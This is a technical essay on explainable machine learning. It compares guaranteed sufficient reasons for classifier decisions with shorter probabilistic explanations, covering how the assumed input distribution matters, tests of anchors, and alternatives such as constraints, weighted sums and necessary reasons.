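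The same paper also reports reductions from a much larger starting set, which contains every feature that occurs in at least one guaranteed explanation. On ionosphere, this set has 33 features, so the reduction to 2.9 is a factor of 11. The relevant factor is 7.4, because a person who wants a guarantee needs only one guaranteed explanation, which has 21.5 features.

Because several of the experiments used adult, it is possible to compare models on nearly the same data:

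| Model for adult | Guaranteed | δ = 0.95 | Reduction factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 6.2 | 1.1 | Izza and colleagues |
| Naive Bayes | 6.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 | Izza and colleagues |
| Random forest | 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | Izza and colleagues |
| Boosted trees | 4.3 | 2 | 2.2 | Wang and colleagues |

The single tree has the smallest reduction. The other three models combine contributions from many features or many trees in a single decision, so favorable values can partly offset unfavorable ones. The last row also has a different distribution and a different method for choosing explanations, so its slightly higher factor may be unrelated to the model.

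### Why the factor is usually two or three

In the naive Bayes experiments, the explanations that always hold average at most 12.2 features, so even cutting each to one feature would not reduce their average size by a factor in the hundreds.

Having few features also limits cancellation. The kr-vs-kp dataset has 36 features. In a vote among 36 equally weighted features, with a threshold of 18 and every feature at 1, a guarantee requires 18 features and δ = 0.95 requires eight, a reduction by a factor of 2.25. In the majority vote with 1,000 features, the factor at δ = 0.95 is about ten. The measured factors are therefore similar to what even an equal vote would give at this size.

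However, a small model can have a larger gap with the right weights. If the model with one heavy feature has only 36 features, an explanation that always holds needs ten of them, while the heavy feature alone fails in about one completion in a thousand. The explanation is therefore ten times smaller at δ = 0.999, a much larger reduction than any in the naive Bayes table.

In trained models, the influence of the features probably declines more gradually than in that model. The few most influential features then account for most of the possible change in the sum, so a guarantee is already short. The next most influential feature still matters enough that leaving it free causes frequent exceptions. On vote, for example, a guarantee takes 5.3 of 16 features and δ = 0.90 still takes 4.0. None of these experiments reports the weights, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

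Another possible reason is that most of the searches returned locally minimal explanations, which can be longer than minimum ones. Izza and colleagues computed both kinds for decision trees and decision diagrams, and the average sizes never differ by more than 0.2 features. The difference can be larger for random forests. On twonorm, the search ended with 4.4 features when it started from a single guaranteed explanation, but with 8.1 when it started from the larger set of all features that occur in at least one guaranteed explanation. The minimum could be lower than either.

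The guaranteed explanations for random forests and binarized networks are also only subset-minimal. Shorter ones may exist, which would make the true reduction smaller. Minimum guaranteed explanations are hard to find even for a single tree. *Using Submodular Optimization to Approximate Minimum-Size Abductive Path Explanations for Tree-Based Models* (Bounia, 2025) addresses how to approximate them. The factor of 7.4 on ionosphere could be an overestimate or an underestimate until someone computes the minimum size of both guaranteed and high-confidence explanations.

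High-confidence explanations can also be many times shorter because one class is much more common than the other among random inputs. If 90% of uniformly random inputs are in the class of x, an explanation only has to raise the probability of that class from 0.90 to 0.95, however many features it takes to guarantee the class. The average sizes for ionosphere do not show how much of the reduction comes from this imbalance.

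### What researchers have not measured

Large reductions are most likely in models with thousands of features of similar weight, such as a linear classifier that judges a document by which words occur in it. None of the experiments that compare the two sizes includes such a model. For an equal vote among 10,000 features, an explanation that holds with probability δ = 0.95 would be about 30 times smaller than one that always holds. Whether the weights of a real text classifier are equal enough for a similar reduction is an open question.

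The experiments also stop at δ = 0.99. At higher thresholds the factors would be even smaller, and in some cases the relaxation would have no effect. For example, xd6 has only nine binary features, so at δ = 0.999999 an explanation can't have even one exception.

Some other work on probabilistic explanations, such as Bounia and Koriche's *Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization* (2023), fixes the number of features and minimizes the share of completions that get a different class. That suits a user who can take in only five features and wants the most reliable five. But calculating a reduction factor requires the size of the explanation at a given error, which this approach doesn't measure.

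Koriche and colleagues also fix the number of features in their September 2026 experiments. Each explanation is a short weighted sum that matches the model's output exactly at the instance, and its weights show how strongly each feature counts and in which direction. On both classification and regression tasks, their two algorithms had consistently lower errors than LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behavior near the instance. This again compares methods at a given size, not explanations with and without a guarantee.

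The missing measurement would not be difficult for a large linear classifier with binary features under the uniform distribution. Sorting the features by score and sampling random completions would give the sizes of both the explanation that always holds and the one that holds with high probability.

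## What happens when the remaining features do not vary as assumed?

In the 1,000-feature model with one heavy feature, fixing feature 1 is nearly always enough under the uniform distribution. The model then predicts class 1 as long as at least 250 of the 999 light features are 1, and each is 1 half the time. Suppose instead that the free features are still independent, but each is 1 with probability p.

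| p | Probability that feature 1 alone gives class 1 | Smallest set for δ = 0.999999 | Smallest guaranteed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 − 3 × 10^−59 | 1 | 251 |
| 0.3 | 0.9998 | 25 | 251 |
| 0.25 | 0.505 | 82 | 251 |
| 0.2 | 0.00006 | 131 | 251 |

The model and the instance are the same in every row, so the confidence in a δ-sufficient reason depends on the distribution as well as the model. The guaranteed explanation does not change with the distribution, because it holds for every completion, however unlikely.

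The probability falls abruptly because lowering p by 0.05 reduces the average number of light features equal to 1 by 50, while the standard deviation of that number is only about 14 near p = 0.25. The same cancellation among light features makes feature 1 almost always succeed as an explanation at p = 0.5 and almost always fail at p = 0.2.

Dependence between the features can make the claimed probability just as wrong. Suppose all the light features copy a single fair coin. Each still equals 1 with probability 1/2, but they are either all 1 or all 0, so feature 1 alone gives class 1 with probability 1/2. Much weaker dependence is enough to invalidate a claim of 0.999999. If some common cause sets all the light features to 0 once in 10,000 cases, feature 1 fails at least 100 times as often as the claim allows. Checking the features one by one would not reveal the problem, because the frequency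 of each light feature would hardly change.

When features depend on each other, one also has to decide whether the fixed values should influence the free ones. Wang and colleagues condition on the fixed values, as the definition of a δ-sufficient reason does. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, instead draw a complete random input and then overwrite the fixed features with their values in x. The two rules agree if the features are independent, but they differ in the single-coin example. With conditioning, fixing one light feature at 1 implies that all the others are 1, so feature 1 and any light feature give class 1 with certainty. With overwriting, the other light features are still all 0 half the time, and any δ above 1/2 requires 251 features.

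### Counting all combinations equally

Computing a probability under the uniform distribution takes no data, and two people with the same model get the same answer. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024), a survey of explanations with guarantees, assumes this distribution throughout.

Many completions may be impossible. In the adult census data, an explanation that fixes a person's sex as male leaves the family role free, so some of its completions are men whose role is "wife". The encoding can make this much worse. If ten binary features represent an occupation with ten possible values, exactly one of them should be 1, so only 10 of their 1,024 combinations are valid. With two such attributes, about one completion in 10,000 is valid. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) calls the assumption that every combination can occur "usually unsupportable".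 Training does little to make a model's outputs sensible on impossible inputs, so a probability computed mostly from them is a poor guide to how the model treats real people.

### Using data

A product distribution can match how often each feature is 1 in the data. This takes only d estimates, and it would have exposed the problem in the table above. But it treats the features as independent, so it still produces male wives and doesn't fix the problem with the single coin.

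Drawing completions directly from a dataset preserves the dependence between features. Bassan and colleagues treat a fixed dataset as a practical substitute for the true distribution, which they say is often computationally infeasible to approximate accurately. But few rows match a long list of fixed values. With 10,000 rows of independent fair binary features, fixing 14 of them leaves on average less than one matching row besides x. When x is the only match, the explanation looks perfect because the only prediction checked is x's own. Short explanations have enough matches unless the required probability is very high. For example, fixing feature 1 at 1 leaves about 5,000 rows, and finding no exception among them shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.0006.

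A learned distribution can fill in combinations that the dataset happens to lack. Wang and colleagues use probabilistic circuits, a type of model that can calculate the probability of any partial input exactly and quickly. They distinguish two measures of how well a set S of fixed features secures a decision. Let f(z) be the classifier's score for input z, let T be the score at which it outputs class 1, and suppose x is in class 1. Then

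$$\text{SDP}(S) = \Pr_z\left[f(z) \ge T \mid z_S = x_S\right], \qquad \text{EP}(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\right].$$

The first is the same-decision probability, which is the probability in the definition of a δ-sufficient reason, with z drawn from the learned distribution. The second is the expected prediction, the average score over the completions.

Wang and colleagues search for sets with a high expected prediction, partly because it is easier to compute than the same-decision probability, which is NP-hard even when the classifier and the distribution are both naive Bayes models. The expected prediction can be computed in polynomial time when the classifier is a boosted tree model and the distribution is a probabilistic circuit. The expected prediction also distinguishes a score of 0.99 from one barely above the threshold, which matters to a doctor who wants to know how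 likely a disease is.

The two measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose T = 0.5, and fixing one set of features always gives a score of 0.55, while fixing another gives 0.99 in 80% of completions and 0.30 in the rest. The first set has a same-decision probability of 1 and an expected prediction of 0.55. The second has a same-decision probability of 0.8 and an expected prediction of about 0.85, so a search for the highest expected prediction selects it even though the decision changes in 20% of completions.

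However, a high expected prediction does put a floor under the same-decision probability. If no completion scores above U, then

$$\text{SDP}(S) > \frac{\text{EP}(S) - T}{U - T}.$$

This holds because completions in class 0 contribute scores below T to the average, and the others contribute at most U. With T = 0.5 and U = 1, an average score of 0.95 ensures a same-decision probability above 0.9. Ensuring 0.999999 this way would take an average of 0.9999995.

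All of these numbers depend on the learned distribution, which Wang and colleagues assume is accurate. At δ = 0.95 a moderate error may not matter, but at δ = 0.999999 the learned model has to be right about combinations that occur once in a million cases, and a dataset of ordinary size contains no examples of most of them. Realistic completions also change what the explanation means. If one feature nearly always equals another, fixing the first can make the decision highly probable even if the classifier uses only the second. This cannot happen under a product distribution, where fixing a feature that the classifier ignores never changes the probability of the decision.

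### Staying close to the instance

Someone who asks about a rejected loan may care most about applicants like themselves. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) draw inputs from a neighborhood of x, with probabilities that fall with the number of features changed:

$$\Pr[z] \propto e^{-\sigma h(z,x)},$$

where h(z, x) is the number of features on which z and x differ. The user chooses σ. This is the same as changing each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), so σ = 0 gives the uniform distribution and a larger σ keeps z closer to x.

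The choice of σ can matter a lot. As an example, we fix only feature 1 in an instance of the 1,000-feature model where feature 1 and exactly 250 light features are 1, which makes the margin 0.

| σ | Average number of light features changed | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | almost 1 |
| 3 | 47 | 0.9999 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Three quarters of the light features are 0, so most changes raise the sum. If hundreds of features change, the increases almost certainly outweigh the decreases. If only one changes, there is a 25% chance that it lowers the sum and moves the input into class 0. At σ = 10 the probability is high again, but only because most completions are identical to x, so even an explanation with no features has a probability of 0.99.

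Koriche and colleagues have a mathematical reason for staying local. Their explanations are weighted sums of at most k features, and their algorithms minimize the sum's average error in matching the model's output over the neighborhood. The chance that the explanation is wrong about the class is at most (1 + e^{−σ})^k times this average error. That factor is the inverse of the probability that a random neighbor agrees with x on all k features, so it shrinks as the neighborhood becomes more local. For k = 5, it falls from 32 at σ = 0 to about 1.3 at σ = 3. However, the faster of their two algorithms needs a number of samples that grows like e^{2σ}.

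Neither the model nor the data determines the right σ. A neighborhood can also contain impossible inputs because the features change independently of each other.

### Finding the smallest set under other distributions

Sorting the features of a linear model by score can fail for a product distribution, because a feature with a high score may be very unlikely to change. The right choice can even depend on the threshold. An example is a linear model with weights (10, 2) and the instance (1, 1), where feature 1 is 1 with probability 0.9 and feature 2 is 1 with probability 0.1.

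- With a threshold of 7, fixing feature 1 secures class 1 with probability 1, and fixing feature 2 with probability 0.9.
- With a threshold of 11, fixing feature 1 secures it with probability 0.1, and fixing feature 2 still does so with probability 0.9.

So no ranking based only on scores and probabilities can always be right. Subercaseaux and colleagues left the general problem open and expect it to require new techniques. In September 2026, Koriche and colleagues still described the result for linear models as the main positive one for explanations that consist of a set of features.

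The exchange argument behind the sorted list requires all features to be equally likely to change from their values in x. The neighborhoods of Koriche and colleagues meet this requirement, so sorting by score is still optimal there for every σ.

If instead every feature is 1 with the same probability p, the features that are 1 in x change with probability 1 − p, and those that are 0 change with probability p. Sorting is still optimal within each group, so the best set of size k consists of the top features from each group, which leaves at most k + 1 candidates. For 1,000 features, there are at most about 251,000 candidates of all sizes, and sampling can estimate the probability of each.

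### Tests of anchors

Several groups have checked whether anchors are as reliable as the search estimates. The search uses sampling to estimate an anchor's precision, which is the probability that the prediction stays the same. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that, for text data, precision cannot in general be calculated exactly. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more accurate only for the distribution that the search uses.

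In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues trained binarized neural networks on three datasets and computed anchors for 300 inputs from each. The average reported precision was above 0.99. They used approximate model counting to estimate the share of all inputs matching each anchor that got the same prediction. On average, this share differed from the reported precision by 0.13 on lending, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.34 on adult. An anchor for adult with a reported precision of 0.99 thus typically held for only about 65% of the matching inputs.

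Part of this gap may come from the change of distribution, because the count weights every combination of feature values equally. Narodytska and colleagues repeated the test with only inputs that differ from the instance in at most half of the free features, and the differences shrank to 0.08 on lending, 0.21 on recidivism and 0.20 on adult. But even this restricted set is not very local. With ten free binary features, for example, 72% of its inputs differ from the instance in four or five of them.

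A stricter test is to look for a single counterexample. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) does this for boosted trees, using a logic solver that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | Average anchor size | Average minimum size with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
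| lending | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| adult | 80.5% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| compas | 84.4% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| recidivism | 99.4% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| german | 99.7% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

An anchor needs only high precision, so a counterexample does not refute it. Any anchor with fewer features than the smallest guaranteed explanation must have a counterexample. The share of anchors with a counterexample rises with the difference between the two average sizes, so the percentages largely reflect how much shorter the anchors are.

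*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) defends the strict test because Ribeiro and colleagues describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". If that is literally true, the anchor should pass as a guaranteed explanation. But Ribeiro and colleagues' formal definition allows exceptions, so the strict test is fair only to their informal description.

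Some of the exceptions are ordinary inputs. In a dataset of animals, Ignatiev and colleagues obtained an anchor for a pit viper, which the model classifies as a reptile. A toad in the same dataset has all the features in the anchor, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

Wang and colleagues measured precision under a learned distribution, which gives little weight to unrealistic inputs. For images of the digits 3 and 5, anchors with a precision target of 0.95 preserved the predicted class with an average probability of 0.66. Wang and colleagues' own explanations, using the same number of pixels, reached 0.86. Anchors did much better on the adult dataset, but the digit result shows that impossible inputs do not account for all the failures. However, the search for anchors on the digits used a different distribution from the test.

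More recent work uses neural network verification, which can prove that no input in a given region changes the class. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) let the free features vary only within a bounded distance of their values in x, and found that heuristic methods still mostly return sets that are not sufficient. Their test excludes distant inputs, but a set fails if even one nearby input changes the class, so the test does not measure precision either.

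### The assumption behind a guarantee

Defenders of probabilistic explanations can reply that a guarantee also depends on an assumption, usually that every combination of feature values is possible. Many of the 251 features in the guaranteed explanation may be there only to rule out inputs that never occur. Marques-Silva acknowledges this possible criticism and points to work that excludes such inputs, which can shorten the explanations.

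However, assuming a distribution is riskier than assuming a set of possible inputs. A guarantee depends only on which inputs are possible, while a probability also depends on how often each one occurs. If the assumed set includes impossible inputs, the guarantee still holds for the real ones, and the only drawback is a longer explanation. The guarantee becomes false only if a real input lies outside the set, for example because it has a value beyond the range considered. A wrong distribution can make a claimed probability of 0.999999 false even if every input it covers is possible.

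One way to reduce this risk is to state the range of distributions for which a short explanation works. In the 1,000-feature model, raising the probability that any light feature is 1 never makes class 1 less likely. Feature 1 alone is therefore a 0.999999-sufficient reason for the all-ones instance under every product distribution in which each light feature is 1 with probability at least 0.32. This condition is much weaker than assuming fair coins. One can check the frequencies against data, but the independence of the features needs a separate check.

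## Can an explanation with a full guarantee be shortened in other ways?

The 1,000-feature model with one heavy feature outputs class 1 exactly when feature 1 is 1 and at least 250 of the 999 light features are 1. That rule has two conditions and no exceptions. A sufficient reason for the all-ones instance needs 251 conditions because it can only list features with their values, so it has to name 250 particular light features instead of requiring "at least 250 of these". Part of the difference in size therefore comes from the language the explanations are written in.

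A more expressive language does not always give a better explanation. "The weighted sum is at least 1250" is a single condition that guarantees class 1, but it only restates the model, and a similar sentence would fit every class-1 decision of every linear model. Counting conditions fairly measures length only if each condition is simple.

The counting rule also relies on the light features having equal weights. Suppose 500 of them have weight 0.5 and 499 have weight 1.5. A rule of the form "feature 1 is 1, and so are at least k light features" must hold even if those k are the lightest ones, so k has to be 500. The model still puts nearly all inputs with feature 1 equal to 1 in class 1, but a random input from this group meets the rule's condition only half the time.

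### Ranges of values

If features have more than two values, an explanation can allow each one a set of values instead of a single value. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from a subset-minimal sufficient reason S. They replace the value of each feature j in S with a set E_j that contains x_j, so that

$$M(z) = M(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } z_j \in E_j \text{ for all } j \in S.$$

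Their algorithm enlarges the sets one feature at a time, as far as the guarantee allows.

In one of their examples, a student's final score is the higher of two marks out of 10: the project mark, and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%). A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project has a score of 8. The quiz and project marks are a sufficient reason for the B, because the project ensures a score of at least 8 and, with a quiz mark of 5, the weighted average cannot exceed 1.5 + 6 + 1 = 8.5. Inflation, in steps of 0.2, widens the quiz mark to anything from 0 to 6.6 and the project mark to anything from 7 to 8.8. The explanation still has two conditions but applies to many more students.

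In another example, a model uses a driver's age group and car color to decide whether the driver is an accident risk. There are three age groups and six colors. For a young adult with a red car, the sufficient reason fixes both features, so it covers only one of the 18 combinations. The inflated version allows two age groups and four colors, so it covers all eight combinations that the model rates as a risk.

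Inflation makes explanations more general without making them shorter. No set can grow to include every value of its feature, because the feature would then be superfluous and S would not be subset-minimal. In the random forest for ionosphere, the guaranteed explanations still have 21.5 features on average after inflation. A δ-sufficient reason can drop most of those features but, unlike an inflated explanation, it needs an assumption about how the free features vary.

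A binary feature can only be fixed or left free. Izza and colleagues could not widen any values on three of their 38 datasets, including xd6, whose features are binary. Inflation would not help in the 1,000-feature model either, unless someone first replaced the light features with a single feature that counts the 1s among them. The sufficient reason would then be "feature 1 is 1 and the count is 999", and inflation would widen the count to between 250 and 999. But this requires knowing in advance that only the count matters.

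### Weighted sums

An explanation can also constrain a combination of features. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models*, proposed explanations of this kind for models that output a number, and their 2026 paper covers classifiers too. They code each binary feature as −1 or +1. An explanation is a list of weights w, at most k of them nonzero, whose weighted sum at x equals the model's output. It applies to every input z with the same weighted sum as x:

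$$w \cdot z = w \cdot x.$$

In an example from Koriche and colleagues, a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8%. The explanation is that a low debt ratio lowers the rate by 3 points and a short credit history raises it by 11. A list of the two features would not show the size or direction of these effects.

A weighted sum may cover more inputs than a list of values because one feature can offset another. With x = (+1, −1, +1) and weights (1, 1, 0), the sum is 0. Inputs that start with −1, +1 give the same sum, so the explanation covers four of the eight inputs, while fixing the first two features covers only two.

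These explanations are themselves probabilistic. For a classifier, the error is the probability that a random input with the same weighted sum gets a different class. Koriche and colleagues tested five-weight explanations in a neighborhood of x where each feature changes with probability 0.27. With the slower of their two algorithms, the average error was 0.007 on a credit approval dataset, 0.094 on adult and 0.225 on Nomao, which has 149 binary features.

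An explanation that fixes a weighted sum of the features and has zero error is no shorter than the shortest sufficient reason. The inputs with the same weighted sum as x include every input that agrees with x on the features with nonzero weights. If they all get the same class as x, those features are a sufficient reason. In the 1,000-feature model, an explanation without exceptions therefore needs at least 251 nonzero weights. It can't express "at least 250" because it is an equation. If exceptions are allowed, a single nonzero weight on feature 1 is enough, but that is the same as fixing feature 1.

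The wider coverage can also hide exceptions close to x. Suppose x = (+1, +1, −1, +1) is in class +1, and the explanation gives each of the first three features a weight of 1. It covers the six inputs in which exactly two of those three features are +1. If the only exception is (+1, +1, −1, −1), the error is 1/6 under the uniform distribution. Fixing the first three features at their values in x would instead cover only x and the exception, so the error would be 1/2.

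### Leaving out impossible inputs

A guarantee can also become shorter if it has to hold for fewer inputs. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, require it only for the set C of inputs that can occur:

$$M(z) = M(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in C \text{ with } z_S = x_S.$$

Every ordinary sufficient reason still meets this requirement, so the smallest explanation never gets longer.

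In their example, a company uses a model to decide which graduates to interview, based on whether they took each of four courses: probability, logic, artificial intelligence and knowledge representation. For a graduate who took all four, the smallest sufficient reasons are knowledge representation with logic, and knowledge representation with probability. Knowledge representation by itself is a 3/4-sufficient reason, because graduates who took it get an interview in six of the eight possible combinations of the other three courses. The two exceptions are the combinations with neither probability nor logic. But the university requires every student to take at least one of those two courses, so the exceptions cannot occur, and knowledge representation by itself guarantees the interview.

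A shorter explanation may apply to fewer people. Gorji and Rubin also explain a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries. The tree has a separate yes/no feature for each of seven age bands. For one patient, the ordinary sufficient reason has four conditions: not in age band 6, not in age band 7, and two clinical findings. Since every patient is in exactly one band, "in age band 1" can replace the first two conditions. That leaves three conditions, but the explanation now covers one age band instead of five.

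The constraints are not always known in advance. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues extract them from the training data as rules without exceptions, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married". The table shows the average size of the smallest guaranteed explanation with and without these rules. A decision list is a series of if-then rules that the model tries in order.

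| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| compas | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
| lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| recidivism | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

The explanations become 1.1 to 2.5 times shorter, which is similar to what most experiments on trained models gained by allowing exceptions.

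However, a rule without exceptions in the training data may have some elsewhere. On held-out data, the rules were about 99% accurate on average. In one of the paper's small examples, the rule that every man who is "not in family" is separated comes from a table of six people, and only one man in the table supports it. With this rule, an explanation for a low predicted income can drop marital status and keep only sex and relationship. The rule is wrong about men who have never married, but the explanation still works for them because the model checks only whether a person is married. It fails for any married man with the relationship "not in family". A δ-sufficient reason has a known limit on how often it may fail, whereas a guarantee based on extracted rules fails at an unknown rate. To reduce this risk, Yu and colleagues' method also lists the rules each explanation depends on, so that a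 person can check them.

Constraints can also produce odd explanations. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of three features are 1, and the constraint is that feature 3 is 0 only when the other two are both 1. For the instance (1, 1, 0), "feature 3 is 0" is then enough to guarantee class 1, although in the model that value counts against class 1. Constraints can also make some explanations redundant. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives the example of one explanation based on being a woman and another based on being pregnant. The first already covers everyone the second applies to.

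In the 1,000-feature model, constraints do not help if the features are independent, because every combination of values can then occur. Even a constraint that at least 249 light features are always 1 would not shorten the explanation. If the explanation fixed feature 1 and fewer than 250 light features at 1, an input with exactly 249 light features at 1 would still be possible, and its sum is 1249. If at least 250 light features were always 1, fixing feature 1 alone would be enough for a guarantee.

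The way data are coded can create such a constraint. If the 999 light features represented 333 attributes with three possible values each, exactly 333 of them would be 1 in every valid input. The all-ones instance would be impossible, and feature 1 alone would guarantee the classification of every valid input in class 1.

### Guarantees near the instance

We can also limit the guarantee to inputs close to x. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines a distance-restricted explanation, which must hold only for completions within a chosen distance of x. For binary features, the distance can be the number of features that differ. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) notes that this definition is the same as the ordinary one when the distance is as large as possible.

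One can check such an explanation by searching for an adversarial example (a nearby input with a different class) that leaves the fixed features unchanged. VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2023) does this for image classifiers. It considers the pixels one at a time and frees a pixel if a verification program proves that small changes to it and the pixels already freed cannot alter the prediction.

In the 1,000-feature model, this restriction removes the gap even at a large distance. If feature 1 is fixed in the all-ones instance, changing up to 749 light features lowers the sum by at most 749, which is the margin. Fixing feature 1 alone therefore guarantees the prediction for distances up to 749. At a distance of 750, the explanation needs all 251 features.

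The distance at which this happens depends on the instance. If feature 1 and 500 light features equal 1, the margin is 250, so feature 1 alone is enough only up to a distance of 250. If exactly 250 light features equal 1, the margin is 0, and even a distance of 1 requires 251 features. Feature 1 alone is still a 0.999999-sufficient reason in all these instances.

A distance-restricted explanation guarantees nothing about inputs far from x. With feature 1 fixed, a guarantee for up to ten changes covers less than one in 10^277 of the completions. A δ-sufficient reason covers nearly all of them, but it can fail after a single change to x. The distance-restricted explanation is therefore more useful against someone who can deliberately alter a few features.

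On realistic image tasks, the distance may have to be very small. *FAME* (2026) cites evidence that even networks trained to resist small changes may have provably safe regions of only a few pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### A model with shorter explanations

One can change the model instead of the explanation. For instance, lowering the threshold of the 1,000-feature model from 1250 to 1000 gives a simpler model that just copies feature 1, so feature 1 alone is always a sufficient reason.

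*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proposes training a neural network to output a set of features along with each prediction. Training penalizes large sets and sets that fail to preserve the prediction when the other features change. This encourages short, sufficient explanations but does not prove that they are sufficient, so a guarantee would still require a separate check.

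Unlike a δ-sufficient reason, this approach replaces the existing model, and the new model can behave differently on real inputs. If each light feature is 1 with probability 0.2, the models with thresholds of 1000 and 1250 disagree on nearly every input in which feature 1 is 1. A short explanation of the new model's decision also does not explain a decision the old model has already made.

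## Is a set of features that almost always suffices a reason for the decision?

In the 1,000-feature model with one heavy feature, feature 1 is a strong candidate for the reason for class 1, because it almost always suffices for class 1 and no input can reach class 1 without it. Almost always sufficing would not be enough on its own, because a set of features can do that without having anything to do with the decision.

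### How much people can take in

The practical argument for allowing exceptions is that it can make explanations shorter. Wang and colleagues point out that absolute certainty often takes many features. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller for the view that more than nine features are probably too many for a person. Nine is the upper limit in the paper's title, "The magical number seven, plus or minus two", but the subtitle refers to limits on processing information in general, so applying the number to explanations of classifiers is an extrapolation. Two studies of explanations from machine learning systems, by Narayanan and colleagues (2018) and Lage and colleagues (2019), are more directly relevant. Both Subercaseaux and colleagues and Koriche and colleagues cite them in favor of short explanations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*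 (2026) also cites cognitive science research showing that people generally prefer short explanations.

If the limit is nine features, many trained models don't need the relaxation, because their guaranteed explanations already average fewer than nine. The relaxation matters more for models such as the random forest trained on ionosphere, whose guaranteed explanations have more than 18.

This evidence can show that an explanation with 251 features is useless to a person, but not that a shorter one gives the reason for the decision.

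### A feature that class 1 cannot do without

Feature 1 is necessary for class 1, as well as almost sufficient for it.

Darwiche and Hirth, in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a feature value necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason for it. Changing one necessary value always changes the decision. In one of their examples, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam, provided they have also applied before, have good grades or have work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. He has two sufficient reasons for admission:

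- the exam and the earlier application
- the exam and the work experience

Passing the exam is therefore necessary. By itself it is enough for admission in seven of the eight completions, so its role is much like that of feature 1.

Darwiche and Hirth also define the complete reason for a decision, which joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". Greg's complete reason is that he passed the exam and either applied before or has work experience. For the all-ones instance of the 1,000-feature model, the complete reason is that feature 1 is 1 and at least 250 light features are 1. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) calls the complete reason "the decision's reason".

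Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, use the complete reason to define necessary reasons. A necessary reason is a feature value, or several joined by "or", that must hold whenever the complete reason does, and from which one can't drop any alternative. For the all-ones instance there are two kinds:

- feature 1 is 1
- at least one of these 750 light features is 1, for any choice of 750

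The shortest is feature 1 alone. Finding it doesn't involve probability, so logic alone identifies the same feature as the relaxation does. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* concludes that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem to suit human preferences better than sufficient ones, partly because they tend to be fewer and more compact. However, they don't always exist for the counterfactual explanations it studies.

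A guaranteed explanation also contains feature 1, but lists it alongside 250 arbitrarily chosen light features.

Darwiche and Hirth allow "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. Greg's admission has two, so they would not complete the sentence "Greg was admitted because..." with any list of his features. By the same rule, neither feature 1 nor any set of 251 features can follow "because" in the 1,000-feature model. Subercaseaux and colleagues are more permissive and write that we might say the model outputs class 1 "because" feature 1 is 1, though they keep the quotation marks around the word.

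The strict rule can give odd results too. The earlier model copies feature 1 on nearly every input, with only d − 1 exceptions. Yet at the all-ones instance, its only sufficient reason is the full set of d features, so under the strict rule, all d features are the reason it outputs class 1.

### The same reason and the opposite decision

An input in which feature 1 and exactly 249 light features are 1 has a weighted sum of 1249, so it is in class 0. Yet it has the feature value that supposedly explains why the all-ones instance is in class 1. This can't happen with a sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth prove that two decisions that share a sufficient reason must be the same.

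A weaker version of their result holds when δ is above 1/2. The same feature values can't be a δ-sufficient reason for both classes, because the probabilities of the two classes add up to 1. But the same input can contain two different sets of values that are δ-sufficient reasons for opposite classes.

Guaranteed reasons for opposite classes always assign different values to at least one feature. Otherwise, some input could have all the values in both sets, and the model would have to put it in both classes. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, call this property coherence. They prove that it holds for explanations checked against every possible input but can fail for those checked only against a sample.

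For example, suppose a sample has just two loan applicants. The bank approves the one with savings and no debts, and refuses the one with debts and no savings. In this sample, "has savings" is always enough for approval and "has debts" is always enough for refusal, but a third applicant may have both. Amgoud and colleagues also prove that no method that works from samples can always return an explanation, keep its explanations coherent and leave out every unnecessary feature.

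High-confidence reasons can conflict in the same way, even in the 1,000-feature model. Suppose we fix 544 light features at 0 and set the rest at random. Half the time feature 1 is 0, which gives class 0. When feature 1 is 1, class 1 needs at least 250 of the other 455 light features to be 1, which happens only about 2% of the time. The 544 zeros are therefore a 0.99-sufficient reason for class 0.

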